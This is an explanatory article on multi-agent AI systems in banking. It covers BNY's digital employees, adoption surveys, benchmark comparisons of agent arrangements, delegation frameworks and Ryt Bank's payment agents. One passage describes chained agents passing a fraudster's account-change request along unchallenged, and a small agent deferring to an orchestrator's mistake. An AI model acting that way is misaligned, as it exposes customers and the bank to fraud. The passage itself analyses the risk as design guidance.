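# Networks of AI agents in financial institutions: delegation, checking, escalation and coordination failures

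## What a network of AI agents does in a financial institution

Banks have automated routine work for decades, mostly with programs that follow a fixed script. Some now give part of that work to AI agents. An agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It works on a task over several steps and can use tools such as databases or payment systems. An agent network is a group of agents that work on shared or connected tasks inside one institution.

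An agent is given a goal, rather than a script in which a programmer has written every step in advance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes how the system breaks the goal into sub-tasks, chooses and calls tools, observes the intermediate results and revises its approach. This helps where cases vary too much to script, but it also means the bank must decide beforehand what each agent may do, who checks the result and when a person takes over.

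### A payment with no country code

Suppose a company in Frankfurt pays a supplier whose address ends in "York", but the country code field in the payment message is empty. The bank's system cannot determine which York the customer meant, so it holds the payment in a queue. In a bank without agents, a clerk looks up the address, enters the code and sends the payment for approval.

In an agent network, an orchestrator takes the payment from the queue. This is the agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Here it asks one agent to find the country and another to correct the record.

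Each of these assignments is a delegation, which means giving another agent or a person a task and the authority needed to do it. The agent that looks up the address needs permission to query a mapping service, while the one that repairs the record needs permission to write in the payment system, a much more dangerous permission.

When the first agent finishes, it passes the task and its information to the next agent in a step called a handoff. If the lookup agent passes on only the code for the United Kingdom, the repair agent cannot detect that the address also fitted a town in Western Australia. The next agent or a person can check the choice if the lookup agent also passes on the address, the candidates and the reason for its choice.

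Escalation means passing a decision to a human because the agent is not allowed to make it alone, or should not. For example, the bank may reserve all payments above a certain amount for its staff. An agent that is allowed to decide should still escalate if the invoice shows no postcode and two Yorks remain equally likely. The bank can write the first kind of rule in one line, but the second kind requires some estimate of how likely the agent is to be right.

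### BNY's digital employees

BNY, a New York bank, faces this problem on a large scale. It moves $2.5 trillion in transactions a day, according to Microsoft, which supplies the bank with cloud computing and AI tools. In May 2026, Microsoft published a case study of the bank's work with agents, according to *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (PYMNTS, 2026).

BNY's payments team used to intervene manually thousands of times a day to fix missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing fields. The bank first tried robotic process automation, which uses software bots to work through a series of screens as a clerk would. Engineers had to script each screen, and BNY's mixture of mainframes and web interfaces made the scripts hard to keep running. Rachel Lewis, who leads AI enablement in the bank's operations, told Microsoft that maintaining the bots left people "effectively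 doing two jobs instead of one".

Her team and BNY's engineers then built the bank's first digital employee for payments. It has one narrow task, in four steps:

1. read the vendor's address on a cross-border payment;
2. call a mapping service to establish the country (whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia);
3. validate the country code;
4. submit the corrected payment to a human for review.

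BNY kept the task narrow because a misrouted payment at this bank can freeze a billion-dollar transfer, and a small task is easier to audit. The fourth step differs from escalation as defined above. As Microsoft describes the process, repairs normally end with human review, whether the address is easy or difficult, so the agent does not have to judge which payments need human attention.

At BNY, a "digital employee" is a bundle of AI agents with its own login and email address, so that it can work in the bank's systems much as a member of staff does. Axios, in *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*, contrasted it with an agent that performs a single task. Each digital employee also has an avatar, an employee number in the corporate directory and a human supervisor, who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Robin Vince, the chief executive, described the supervisor's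 duties for one digital employee, nicknamed Payment Pete, as training, quality control and something like a performance review. Cyprus Mail reported his remarks in an article on banks' use of agents, and added that BNY's digital employees can talk to each other.

OpenAI (2025), another of the bank's suppliers, describes the technical side of the same arrangement. The digital employees run on Eliza, BNY's internal AI platform, which has an orchestrator layer and sets permissions for all models and tools. Staff who once handled the tasks now train the digital employees. Neither supplier explains how the agents in the payments bundle divide the four steps, so the public record covers the bundle's inputs and outputs but little of the coordination between its agents.

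A second digital employee handles clients' questions about payments. When a fund manager in Hong Kong writes at two in the morning, New York time, to ask why a transfer has not settled, the digital employee reads the message, assesses its urgency, pulls records from several systems, drafts a reply and queues it for a human manager. Others handle reconciliation (matching two sets of records against each other), anomaly detection and quality assurance. All these digital employees go into production only after a long approval process.

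The number has grown, though counts differ. BNY reported more than 100 in October 2025 and roughly 140 with its results in April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BNY's AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026). Microsoft's figure is "nearly 140". An executive of BNY Pershing, which serves financial advisers, said 160 at a conference, according to The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices*. The counts may have been made on different dates or covered different things.

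Microsoft reports that the payments agent has cut validation times from five or six minutes to under 30 seconds. Open investigations in payments fell by nearly 80%, and client inquiries that used to wait for days are now closed the same day.

These are the bank's own results, and a supplier with an interest in good ones published them. PYMNTS repeated the figure of nearly 80% in October 2026, but its article draws on Microsoft's case study and is not a second measurement. The case study gives no error rate, before or after. It also doesn't specify whether the 30 seconds include the human reviewer's time, which may well be the slowest part of the process. It reports a fall in open investigations without a starting number or a period, and the fall could come from faster closing of cases, fewer new cases or other changes in the team's work. The gain in speed is plausible for a task this small,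 but nobody outside the bank can tell whether the repairs are as accurate as the clerks' were.

BNY has also run a pilot with Microsoft in which agents on both sides of a US Treasury bill trade negotiated the price within preset limits, as PYMNTS reported in *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*. The pilot's protocol records the messages, control checks and human decisions. Such a trade goes beyond a network inside one institution because the two sides want different prices.

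### How common such networks are at the end of 2026

Surveys give shares from 30% to 80% for firms that use agents, depending on whom the surveyors asked and what they counted.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It found agentic AI, its term for systems of agents, in "active adoption" at 52% of them, which is the figure people quote most readily. That figure includes the 29% of firms that were piloting agents, while the other 23% were scaling them or transforming their business with them. The university's own announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), uses the weaker word "experimenting" for the same 52%.

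Financial technology companies were ahead of traditional institutions, at 57% against 45%, but most of that lead was in pilots. The two groups were almost level in deployed systems, at 25% and 23%. Firms took part voluntarily and rated themselves, and smaller institutions made up a relatively large share of the sample. The centre also warns that firms with an interest in AI may have been more likely to respond.

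The Hong Kong securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions in July and August 2026. Six (30%) used agents in their operations and another five (25%) were piloting them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. A KPMG survey of June 2026, which Cyprus Mail cites, found that 51% of banks were piloting agents.

The highest share of firms that had deployed agents comes from the United Kingdom, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (26 October 2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 respondents, 105 answered the full questionnaire, and 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

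In the same survey, most agents recommend an action, and a human decides and carries it out. The law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that only 2% of firms had deployed agents with broad autonomy, which is about two firms if the base is the 105 full answers. Fewer than 10% expected agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers, even with planned uses included.

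BNY's payments agent fits this pattern because it prepares payments for a person to review. Agents at the Swiss bank UBS do more, though a person still makes the decision. An executive told the reporters of an article carried by Cyprus Mail that the agents can trade and complete money transfers once a financial adviser has agreed the transaction with the client.

One objection to all these percentages is that the word "agent" has no settled meaning. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026), an article for the trade publication Risk.net, argues that without a clear definition or a way to gauge the return on investment, claims of adoption call for "a pinch of salt". The Cambridge centre did define its term, as systems capable of planning, tool use and iterative reasoning, but it relied on each firm to judge whether its software met the definition, so a firm could have counted a relabelled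 search assistant.

The other objection is that such networks are rare. The consultancy Deloitte wrote that real uses of agentic AI in banking were "still uncommon and emerging" and that simple agents for search and retrieval often dominated. It based this on interviews with five technology executives and several of its own specialists between December 2024 and March 2025. The claim that agents are uncommon now looks out of date, because the later surveys, despite their faults, are unlikely to all be wrong about their spread. The claim that simple agents often dominate has held up better, and the British finding on decision support is consistent with it.

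The percentages don't distinguish firms with a single agent from firms with a network, so the number of institutions that run networks is unknown, though it must be smaller than the number that use agents. According to Deloitte, JPMorgan Chase, like BNY, has a system of several specialised agents. It answers questions about legal documents with a reported accuracy of 92.9%. Many other networks are still only designs. In one that Deloitte describes, an agent reviews a money-laundering alert, a second examines the customer's transactions, and a third writes up the findings for a human to validate.

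### An invented payment-repair desk

The published accounts leave out most of what happens between agents, so the example below illustrates it. The bank desk and all its figures are made up.

The invented desk receives 10,000 stopped payments a day. Five agents handle each payment in turn:

- The intake agent reads the stopped payment and establishes what is wrong with it.
- The address lookup agent finds out which country the address belongs to.
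- The sanctions screening agent checks the parties and the country.
- The repair agent writes the missing or corrected data into the payment record.
- The submission agent gathers the results and puts the payment forward for approval.

Sanctions screening compares the names, banks and countries in a payment with official lists of those the bank may not deal with. On this desk it comes after the lookup because the screening agent has to compare the country and cannot check an empty field. If the lookup agent supplied the wrong country, the screening agent would check that country instead of the right one.

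The last two agents are separate because of the maker-checker rule, the banking rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not also approve it. The repair agent is the maker, so it cannot approve its own correction, and the submission agent has no authority to alter the record. None of the five agents gives the approval, and the bank still has to decide which payments a person must see before they are sent.

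A bank would want such a desk because of the volume of payments. BNY reports that its old validations took five or six minutes each. At that rate, 10,000 payments a day would take clerks 833 to 1,000 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of 104 to 125 people.

Small faults also add up at this volume. Agents hand each payment on four times, which makes 40,000 handoffs a day. If one handoff in a thousand loses a piece of information, the invented desk has 40 such losses a day, and the agent that receives the incomplete record may have no sign that anything is missing.

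## Choosing between one agent and several, and dividing the work

The hypothetical payment-repair desk uses five agents, but a bank could give the whole job to one agent or leave much of it to ordinary software. Each extra agent adds another handoff and more computing. The bank benefits from using several agents only if they make fewer mistakes than one agent would, or if its controls require two tasks to stay separate.

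### Five arrangements and their scores

Researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tested when a team does better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave the same tasks to agents in five arrangements:

- Single: one agent does all the work and keeps everything it has found in view.
- Independent: three agents work without contact, and a program joins their answers end to end without comparing them.
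- Centralized: an orchestrator divides the task among three agents, checks what they return and can send them back to work, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralized: three agents exchange findings and arguments over three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send one another a limited number of messages.

The study used six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Its current version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a language model, an arrangement and a benchmark. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks, but only eight on the other two because Anthropic had withdrawn one model by then. They kept prompts and tools the same across arrangements. They also aimed to match the computing budget, so that differences in scores would reflect the arrangement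 and not the amount of computation.

The largest gains and losses came from two benchmarks. Finance-Agent consists of questions that a junior analyst would answer from company filings, and each typically takes an expert 15 to 30 minutes. In PlanCraft, agents must find the sequence of moves that makes an object in the game Minecraft.

| Arrangement | Finance-Agent score | PlanCraft score | Average turns per task, all six benchmarks |
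|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 34.9% | 56.8% | 7.2 |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 60.9% | 33.2% | 26.1 |
| Centralized | 63.1% | 28.2% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% | 44.3 |

A turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues report the independent agents' result on Finance-Agent only as a 57% gain over the single agent, and the 55% in the table is calculated from that gain. The centralized team's 80.8% gain is also relative and equals 28 percentage points. Even this team failed on more than a third of the questions.

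The agents' records show why the two benchmarks differ so much. A single agent with a question about a merger searched the news, then the filings, and then followed one lead after another without researching the question broadly enough. With an orchestrator, one agent took news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the operational effects on the companies. None of them had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

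Crafting an object has no such separate parts. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the wall, all in three turns. The centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because the recipe lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Messages about them used budget the agents needed for planning. All four kinds of team did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, by 39% (hybrid) to 70% (independent).

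On Finance-Agent, three agents that never communicated achieved about 70% of the gain from the centralized system. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making three searches instead of one, rather than from the orchestrator. Joining three answers end to end may also raise the score by itself, because the graders mark against a list of expected points and a longer answer can contain more of them.

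On the other benchmarks, teams gained less or did worse than a single agent. WorkBench, which covers office tasks such as email, calendars and customer records, resembles payment repair more than financial analysis does. A single agent completed 62.9% of its tasks, the centralized team 62.1% and the decentralized team 66.4%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average effect was a loss of 0.3%.

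Teams also helped less where the single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues estimated the turning point at a single-agent score of about 45%. Above that score, a team has fewer failures to correct, but its agents still use part of their budget to message one another. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the single agent averaged 52.2% and every kind of team scored slightly lower.

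### How well these findings hold up

The computing budgets may not have been equal. The study's settings allowed a single agent at most 10 steps on a task, a decentralized team 27, and the three agents under an orchestrator 45 in total. Part of the 80.8% could therefore come from more work rather than a better arrangement. Extra work cannot explain everything, though, because it did not help the teams on PlanCraft.

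To generalise from the scores, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that estimates a configuration's success rate. It has 19 terms, for factors such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the messages between agents. They tested it by cross-validation, fitting the formula to part of the data and checking it on the rest. It explained 37% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373), or 41% with a different measure of the model's ability.

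A simpler formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents does almost as well as the full one, with an R² of 0.360. The other terms, which include all the coordination measures, add 0.013. The full formula ranks last of the four versions tested on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra terms.

The formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best of the five in 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for random guessing. For three newer models tested on a web research benchmark (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), it picked the hybrid arrangement each time, but hybrid was not the best for any of them.

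The 45% threshold is also less certain than it appears. Kim and colleagues calculated it by dividing one regression coefficient by another. The first coefficient, for the number of agents, has a p-value of 0.487, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about half the time. The second measures how much a high single-agent score reduces the benefit of adding agents. This effect looks strong in the simplest calculation (p = 0.004), but the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and after allowing for that, the researchers treat the effect as a tendency, not a confirmed result.

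They still call the fading benefit of teams their most robust finding. But the coefficient that passed the stricter test shows only that success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent also does well. That could be true even if the benefit did not fade at all.

The 45% rule has exceptions on both sides of the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the single agent averaged 34.4%, yet the centralized team did 19.2% worse. On WorkBench, the single agent scored well above 45%, yet the decentralized team did 5.6% better. The rule did hold for 15 of the 16 pairings (94%) of a model with one of the two software benchmarks, though each of those scores rests on only 20 tasks. A bank can take a high single-agent score as a reason to doubt that a team will help, but it should not treat 45% as a cut-off.

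Kim and colleagues report "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized ones. These figures are easier to misread, because they estimate the extra computing that results from coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The estimates come from the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in the agents' traces (the stored records of their messages, tool calls and actions).

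The difference in wrong answers is far smaller. Across all six benchmarks, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The centralized team's ratio to the single agent was 1.01, so it would be wrong to tell a risk committee that an orchestrator cuts errors to a quarter. In the regression, neither the amplification factor (p = 0.658) nor its combination with the number of tools significantly predicted performance, but its combination with the single-agent score did (p = 0.022). However, each arrangement has the same factor value on every benchmark, so the regression can hardly separate the factor's effect from other differences between the arrangements.

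### Whether stronger models still need a team

The models in the main comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and single agents have improved since. When Finance-Agent was new, OpenAI's o3 model answered 48.3% correctly at $3.69 an answer, according to The Decoder. On 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 69.47% at $4.83 a question, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56%, according to the *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* from Vals AI, which runs the benchmark.

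The best score in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* was 64.37% in May 2026. A month later the best score in *Finance Agent v2* was 57.86%, but the two are not directly comparable because Vals AI had introduced harder questions and stricter marking. An answer now gets no credit if it misses any fact the graders consider essential. Each model works alone with the same six tools, so the scores measure what single agents can do.

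If the 45% rule holds, a team should now add little on this benchmark as a whole. Kim and colleagues' web research tests of three newer models fit this expectation. Moving from a single agent to the best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The model that scored highest alone gained the least, although three models on one benchmark are thin evidence.

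The study's results by supplier are evidence against this threshold. On Finance-Agent, OpenAI's models scored 46.5% alone, just over the threshold, and 79% under an orchestrator. The 79% figure calls for caution, because the three suppliers' scores under an orchestrator average well above the 63.1% that the study gives for all models together.

The latest leaders also remain weak at some kinds of work. In the June results, no model scored above 23% on financial modelling or on the analysis of past takeovers. A team of agents may not help much with these tasks, despite the low scores, because Vals AI attributes the failures to long chains of calculation in which each figure depends on the one before. Such work resembles PlanCraft more than a search that several agents can share. The benefit of a team on ordinary financial research has probably shrunk, but the leaderboard cannot show by how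 much.

### Three ways to divide the work

A bank that does want several agents can divide the work by process step, by specialist role or by access to data.

The invented desk divides its work by the steps of the process. Bandara, Gore and colleagues recommend this kind of division in *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (2025), with one responsibility and one tool for each agent. Their example pipeline turns news into podcasts. One agent searches for articles, another filters them by topic, a third extracts the text, and so on. When something goes wrong, the engineers can see which step failed. The drawback is that each agent depends on what the previous one passed on.

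Their most useful lesson for a bank is that a step may not need an agent. One agent had to publish the finished script on the software platform GitHub through a general-purpose connection with many tools. It chose tools inconsistently and filled in their settings differently from run to run, and rewriting its instructions didn't fix this. The step became stable after the engineers replaced the connection with a single function written for the purpose.

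They also advise against using an agent at all for an operation that needs no reasoning about language, such as writing to a database. A plain function is cheaper and faster, gives the same result every time and is easy to test. This advice comes from experience with one pipeline outside finance, not a controlled comparison, but the reasoning also applies to payments. For example, once the country is known, writing its code into a payment record is a database operation.

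One way to divide the work is to give each agent a specialist role, as in a team of professionals. *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for credit assessment. One agent checks and formats the applicant's data, another writes a profile of the applicant, and a third calculates figures such as the debt-to-income ratio. Four more agents then assess one aspect of the case each: credit history, income stability, existing debt and the possible reward for the lender. Another agent weighs risk against reward, and an orchestrator approves or rejects the loan.

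On 200 cases from a German credit dataset, the team classified more applicants correctly than a single agent with the same subtasks. With GPT-4o, the team scored 51% and the single agent 42.5%. With o3-mini, they scored 53.5% and 45.5%. A team that mixed the two models scored highest, at 60%, but it has no single-agent counterpart, so the division of roles may not be the reason for its higher score.

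None of these scores would satisfy a lender. A coin toss between "good" and "bad" is right half the time, so the single agents did worse than chance and the teams with one model did only slightly better than chance. The teams classified 16 or 17 more applicants out of 200 correctly than the single agents did, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Jajoo and colleagues also do not compare the agents with statistical credit scoring, which lenders already use.

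How the agents were arranged seems to have mattered more than their number. A version in which all agents worked side by side reached 46%, and a version with two layers reached 53.8%. Later agents may have corrected earlier ones, though how well agents check each other is a separate question. Dividing the roles did not remove bias. When the researchers changed applicants from male to female and nothing else, the decision changed in 14 of 115 cases.

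Dividing work by data access is meant to limit what any one agent can see or change. The desk's lookup agent, for example, does not need to see the customer's account balance. A bank that advises a company on a secret takeover must keep that information from its traders, so the two departments cannot share an agent that remembers both sides' work. Accuracy scores cannot show whether such a split is worthwhile, because its benefit is the harm it prevents.

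Restricting what each agent can see can also reduce accuracy. An agent that sees only the address cannot use the postcode on the invoice to decide between two places called York. The bank can reduce the problem by drawing the boundary around all the documents a decision requires, rather than around each database. Where no rule requires a boundary, splitting the work by step or role is justified only if it improves results.

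### What several agents cost

Model suppliers charge by the token, and agents that exchange messages use more tokens. Kim and colleagues report an "overhead" of 58% for independent agents, 263% for decentralized teams, 285% for centralized teams and 515% for hybrid teams, compared with a single agent that took an average of 7.2 turns on the same tasks. They also describe these figures as token budgets, but the percentages exactly match the extra turns.

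The number of tokens used per success is a better guide to cost. A centralized team used 3.1 times as many tokens per success as a single agent, a decentralized team 2.8 times and a hybrid team 5 times. The single agent and the centralized team had almost the same average success rate, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens per task. That is hard to reconcile with the study's reported average of 4,800 reasoning tokens for every arrangement, unless that figure leaves out some of the tokens used.

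Kim and colleagues also quote Anthropic's figure that agents use 15 times more tokens. They do not say what agents are being compared with, so the figure does not help in choosing between one agent and several.

Whether tripling the cost matters depends on the task. The current leader on Finance-Agent costs $4.83 a question, so tripling that would bring it to about $15, which is little compared with the cost of half an hour of an analyst's time. The extra cost matters more for a payment repair, which saves only a few minutes of a clerk's time.

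When agents confer with one another, the number of turns grows faster than the size of the team. According to a curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their data, going from three agents to six would nearly triple the turns, from about 24 to 69. The desk's agents pass each payment along a line instead of conferring, so a sixth agent would add only one more handoff.

A bank could try to save money by using cheaper models for some of the agents. In a small test on web research, centralized teams that mixed strong and weaker models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the strong model. Mixed teams scored higher when the strong model was used for the agents that did the work rather than for the orchestrator, by two to five points in three pairs of teams.

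### The desk's 490 wrong payments

Suppose each of the five steps on the invented desk is right 99% of the time, and that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. A payment comes out right only if all five steps are right. The probability of this is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times:

0.99^5 = 0.951, or 95.1%

Of 10,000 payments a day, about 490 are therefore wrong. A single step with the same accuracy would produce 100 errors.

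The figure of 490 wrong payments a day assumes that errors at different steps are independent. The number could range from 100, if every step failed on the same difficult payments, to 500, if no two errors fell on the same payment, so 490 is close to the worst case. A real desk would probably do somewhat better, because a confusing address is likely to cause trouble at several steps.

Merging the five agents into one wouldn't solve the problem. If the one agent still has to get five steps right, each with 99% accuracy, it also produces 490 errors. The bank would avoid only the desk's 40 daily losses at handoffs.

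The bank gains more by removing uncertain steps. On this desk, ordinary software could write the country code into the record and gather the results for approval. If the software makes no errors, three uncertain steps remain (establishing the fault, finding the country and screening the parties), so 0.99^3 = 97.0% of payments are right and about 297 are wrong, 193 fewer than before. To get down to 100 errors with all five agents, the bank would have to raise the accuracy of each step to 99.8%.

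### When one agent or ordinary software is enough

Ordinary software is the better choice for a step if someone can write down the rule in advance and the input always has the same form. Validating a country code, enforcing a payment limit, updating a record and comparing a name with a sanctions list all meet this test, although judging a near match may not. Software is also better where the bank must be able to repeat a decision exactly.

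For work that does need language or judgement, one agent is a sensible starting point, and the case for keeping to one is strong if most of these conditions hold:

- Each step depends on the result of the step before.
- All the material for a case fits within what one model can read at once.
- The single agent already gets most cases right on the bank's own work.
- The agent can have every permission the job requires without breaking the maker-checker rule or a barrier between departments.
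- The volume is high and each case is worth little, so that extra tokens are a large part of the cost.

For the invented desk, these criteria favour using one agent to read the stopped payment and find the country, and software to write the result and submit it. Approval has to remain separate, whether a person or a system prepares the payment. A second agent would be worth testing for cases that divide into independent searches, such as investigations that draw on company registers, news and past transactions.

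A bank can't rely on the published scores to make this decision, because they come mostly from research tasks, and tests of trading agents have weaknesses of their own. The bank can instead run one agent and the proposed team on the same past payments with the same token budget. It needs several thousand payments, because with 200, as in the credit test, the difference between 98% and 99% accuracy is only two payments.

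## Delegating a task and the authority to carry it out

After dividing the work, a bank has to decide what each agent may do to complete its task. The instruction "Find the country for this payment" doesn't specify which documents the agent may read, whether it may change the payment record or what it should do if two countries fit. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) says a bank must establish the limits of the delegation, the consequence of errors and who can intervene.

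### What a delegation contains

A full delegation has seven parts. For the address lookup agent on the invented payment-repair desk, they could look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find the country of the supplier's address in one stopped payment |
| Inputs | The payment message and the invoice |
| Limits | Make no more than five searches and don't contact the customer |
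| Authority | Read the two documents and query the mapping service, but change nothing |
| Deadline | Two minutes |
| Proof of completion | The country code and the evidence that rules out other places with the same name |
| Route back | Return the case to the orchestrator, with all the candidates, if more than one still fits |

A limit is part of an agent's instructions, and the agent can misread or ignore it. The agent's authority is what the bank's systems will let it do, whatever its instructions are. If breaking a limit would be costly, the bank should enforce it by restricting the agent's authority.

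The bank can write the delegation once as a template. For each of 10,000 payments a day, ordinary software can then fill in the payment number and attach the documents.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), published at Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for delegation among agents and people that also includes most of these parts. The three researchers built no system and ran no tests, so they give reasons for designing a network in a certain way but no evidence that such a network makes fewer mistakes.

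In their framework, before the work starts, the two sides agree on how the delegate will report progress, what private data it may see and how much it may decide for itself. They call a narrow task with strict instructions, such as the country lookup, "atomic execution". In "open-ended delegation", the delegate may set its own sub-tasks and give them to others, as an agent investigating a suspicious customer might.

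### How much to delegate

The framework lists 11 properties of a task that affect how much to delegate, including its complexity, its cost and the harm a failure would cause. For payments, reversibility and verifiability matter most.

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects of a task. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email as reversible, and sending one or executing a trade as irreversible. A clerk can correct a wrong country code while a payment is still in the queue, but once the bank has released the payment, it may not get the money back. The bank can therefore give an agent more freedom to edit payments than to release them, provided that each payment is checked between the two steps.

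Reversibility also determines what should happen after a failure. If an agent fails at a reversible task, the network can automatically reassign it to another agent. If the task is critical and irreversible, then under the framework, the work should stop or go to a person.

Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result. The researchers propose a rule called "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If there isn't, the agent splits the task further until each piece can be verified this way.

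This rule is harder to follow than it sounds. Software can verify that "AU" is a valid country code, but not that the customer meant the York in Western Australia. Splitting the lookup into smaller tasks doesn't remove that uncertainty. A sixth step with the same 99% accuracy would also raise wrong payments at the invented desk from about 490 to 585 a day, unless the new check caught enough errors to offset the increase.

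The framework also doesn't specify how to weigh the 11 properties against one another, so two banks could apply it carefully to the same task and grant different amounts of authority.

### Doubtful instructions that nobody challenges

People in organisations carry out many instructions without thinking them over, as long as the instructions seem normal for the job. Organisation theorists call this range a zone of indifference. Tomašev and colleagues argue that today's AI models have a wide one, because they comply with any request that doesn't clearly break a safety rule or their standing instructions. A doubtful instruction can then pass unchallenged down a long chain of agents.

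Suppose someone emails a bank asking it to use a new address and account number for a supplier. A customer-service agent passes the request to an orchestrator, which passes it to a repair agent. Each has permission to handle such requests, and each may assume that another checked who sent the email, so a fraudster's request can pass through all three without being questioned.

Differences in ability can make this worse. Aviation researchers found that a large gap in rank or experience could discourage junior crew from speaking up and lead senior crew to leave out details. Language models tend to agree with whoever instructs them, so a small repair agent may not object to a more capable orchestrator's mistake.

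The researchers propose that agents notice when a permitted request is still ambiguous, and then challenge it or ask a person. But they offer no tested method for detecting such ambiguity, and they warn that people who receive too many of these questions start to approve them without much thought. The danger is plausible, but its frequency is unknown because their argument rests on studies of human organisations and individual models, not on a count of how often agents in a chain pass on bad instructions.

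For cases it can foresee, a bank doesn't have to rely on an agent's judgement. For instance, the payment system can send every change of account number to a person, whichever agent asks for it.

### Three ways to choose the delegate

With fixed routing, programmers decide in advance which agent gets each kind of task. The invented desk works this way, since every payment passes through the same five agents. The bank can test every route before putting the system into use. The weakness is that a case may fit none of the routes, so the system needs a default destination for such cases, usually a person.

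An orchestrator can instead read each case and choose an agent. This helps when cases vary, but the orchestrator can choose the wrong agent. It can also become a bottleneck, and the work stops if it fails.

Bidding lets agents allocate tasks without a central agent choosing who does each one. In the Contract Net Protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith described in 1980, an agent announces a task, other agents bid according to their abilities, and the announcing agent selects a bidder. Tomašev and colleagues favour a modern version for large networks. Their sample bid includes an estimated cost of $5 in digital currency, an estimated time of 300 seconds, a privacy guarantee, an expiry date and a bond of 50 cents.

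They argue that a central register of agents is unlikely to scale to markets with millions of agents that belong to many owners, but a bank with 140 digital employees can keep a list. The bond makes little sense inside one bank, where a penalty would only move the bank's own money from one account to another. Bids also depend on each agent's estimate of its own ability, and the researchers point out that current models are prone to overconfidence. They also acknowledge that bidding could send a task back and forth between barely qualified agents.

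Fixed routing is better for routine payment repair, where the bank knows the steps and has one agent for each. Having an orchestrator choose the agent suits incoming requests of many kinds. Bidding might help spread work among similar agents with different workloads, though an ordinary queue can do that too.

### A transfer at Ryt Bank

Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia, lets customers make a transfer by typing a message or sending a picture of a bill. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, Ryt AI. Its four agents all run on the same in-house language model, with separate additional training for each job. The order of the steps is fixed, but one agent chooses which specialist handles the request.

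A request to send 10 ringgit to a friend goes through five steps:

1. The guardrails agent checks the message for attempts to manipulate the system, illegal requests and other violations. It blocks a message that fails.
2. The intent agent sorts the message into one of six categories, such as payment, account inquiry or general question.
3. The payment agent extracts the recipient's name, bank, account or phone number, amount and reference. A program then checks the fields (the amount must be above zero, for example), and the agent asks the customer for anything missing.
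4. The bank's payment system checks the balance and the transaction limits, and screens the transfer for money laundering.
5. The customer sees a summary and approves, declines or edits it.

Malaysian rules require the customer to act on every transfer. A transfer to another person also needs a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or password, if the amount or the day's total exceeds 250 ringgit. For payments to merchants, the threshold applies to each payment, not the day's total.

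In this process, the customer makes the final check instead of bank staff. This check is stronger in one respect than a repair desk's, because the customer knows which friend the money is for, while a clerk reviewing a payment to "York" has to work out what somebody else meant. The customer may still approve a wrong account number without reading it closely.

The researchers tested the system on 2,000 conversations, which a language model drafted and experts corrected. They compared five models on accuracy, speed, cost, risk and language. The paper gives those scores only in a chart, on a scale from 0 to 1, and doesn't report error rates for individual agents. Readers therefore cannot tell how often the payment agent extracted the wrong amount or recipient.

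Chua and colleagues, some of whom work for the bank or its AI developer, report the bank's own results from live use. The system had more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month. In the production logs, the model made up information in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mostly in answers to general questions.

For transfers and bill payments, the bank lets agents make something up in up to 0.5% of cases. If that rate applied to each of the 80,000 transactions, agents could make something up in as many as 400 a month before the customer's check. The paper describes such cases as rare in payments but doesn't report how many there were, or how many wrong transfers customers approved.

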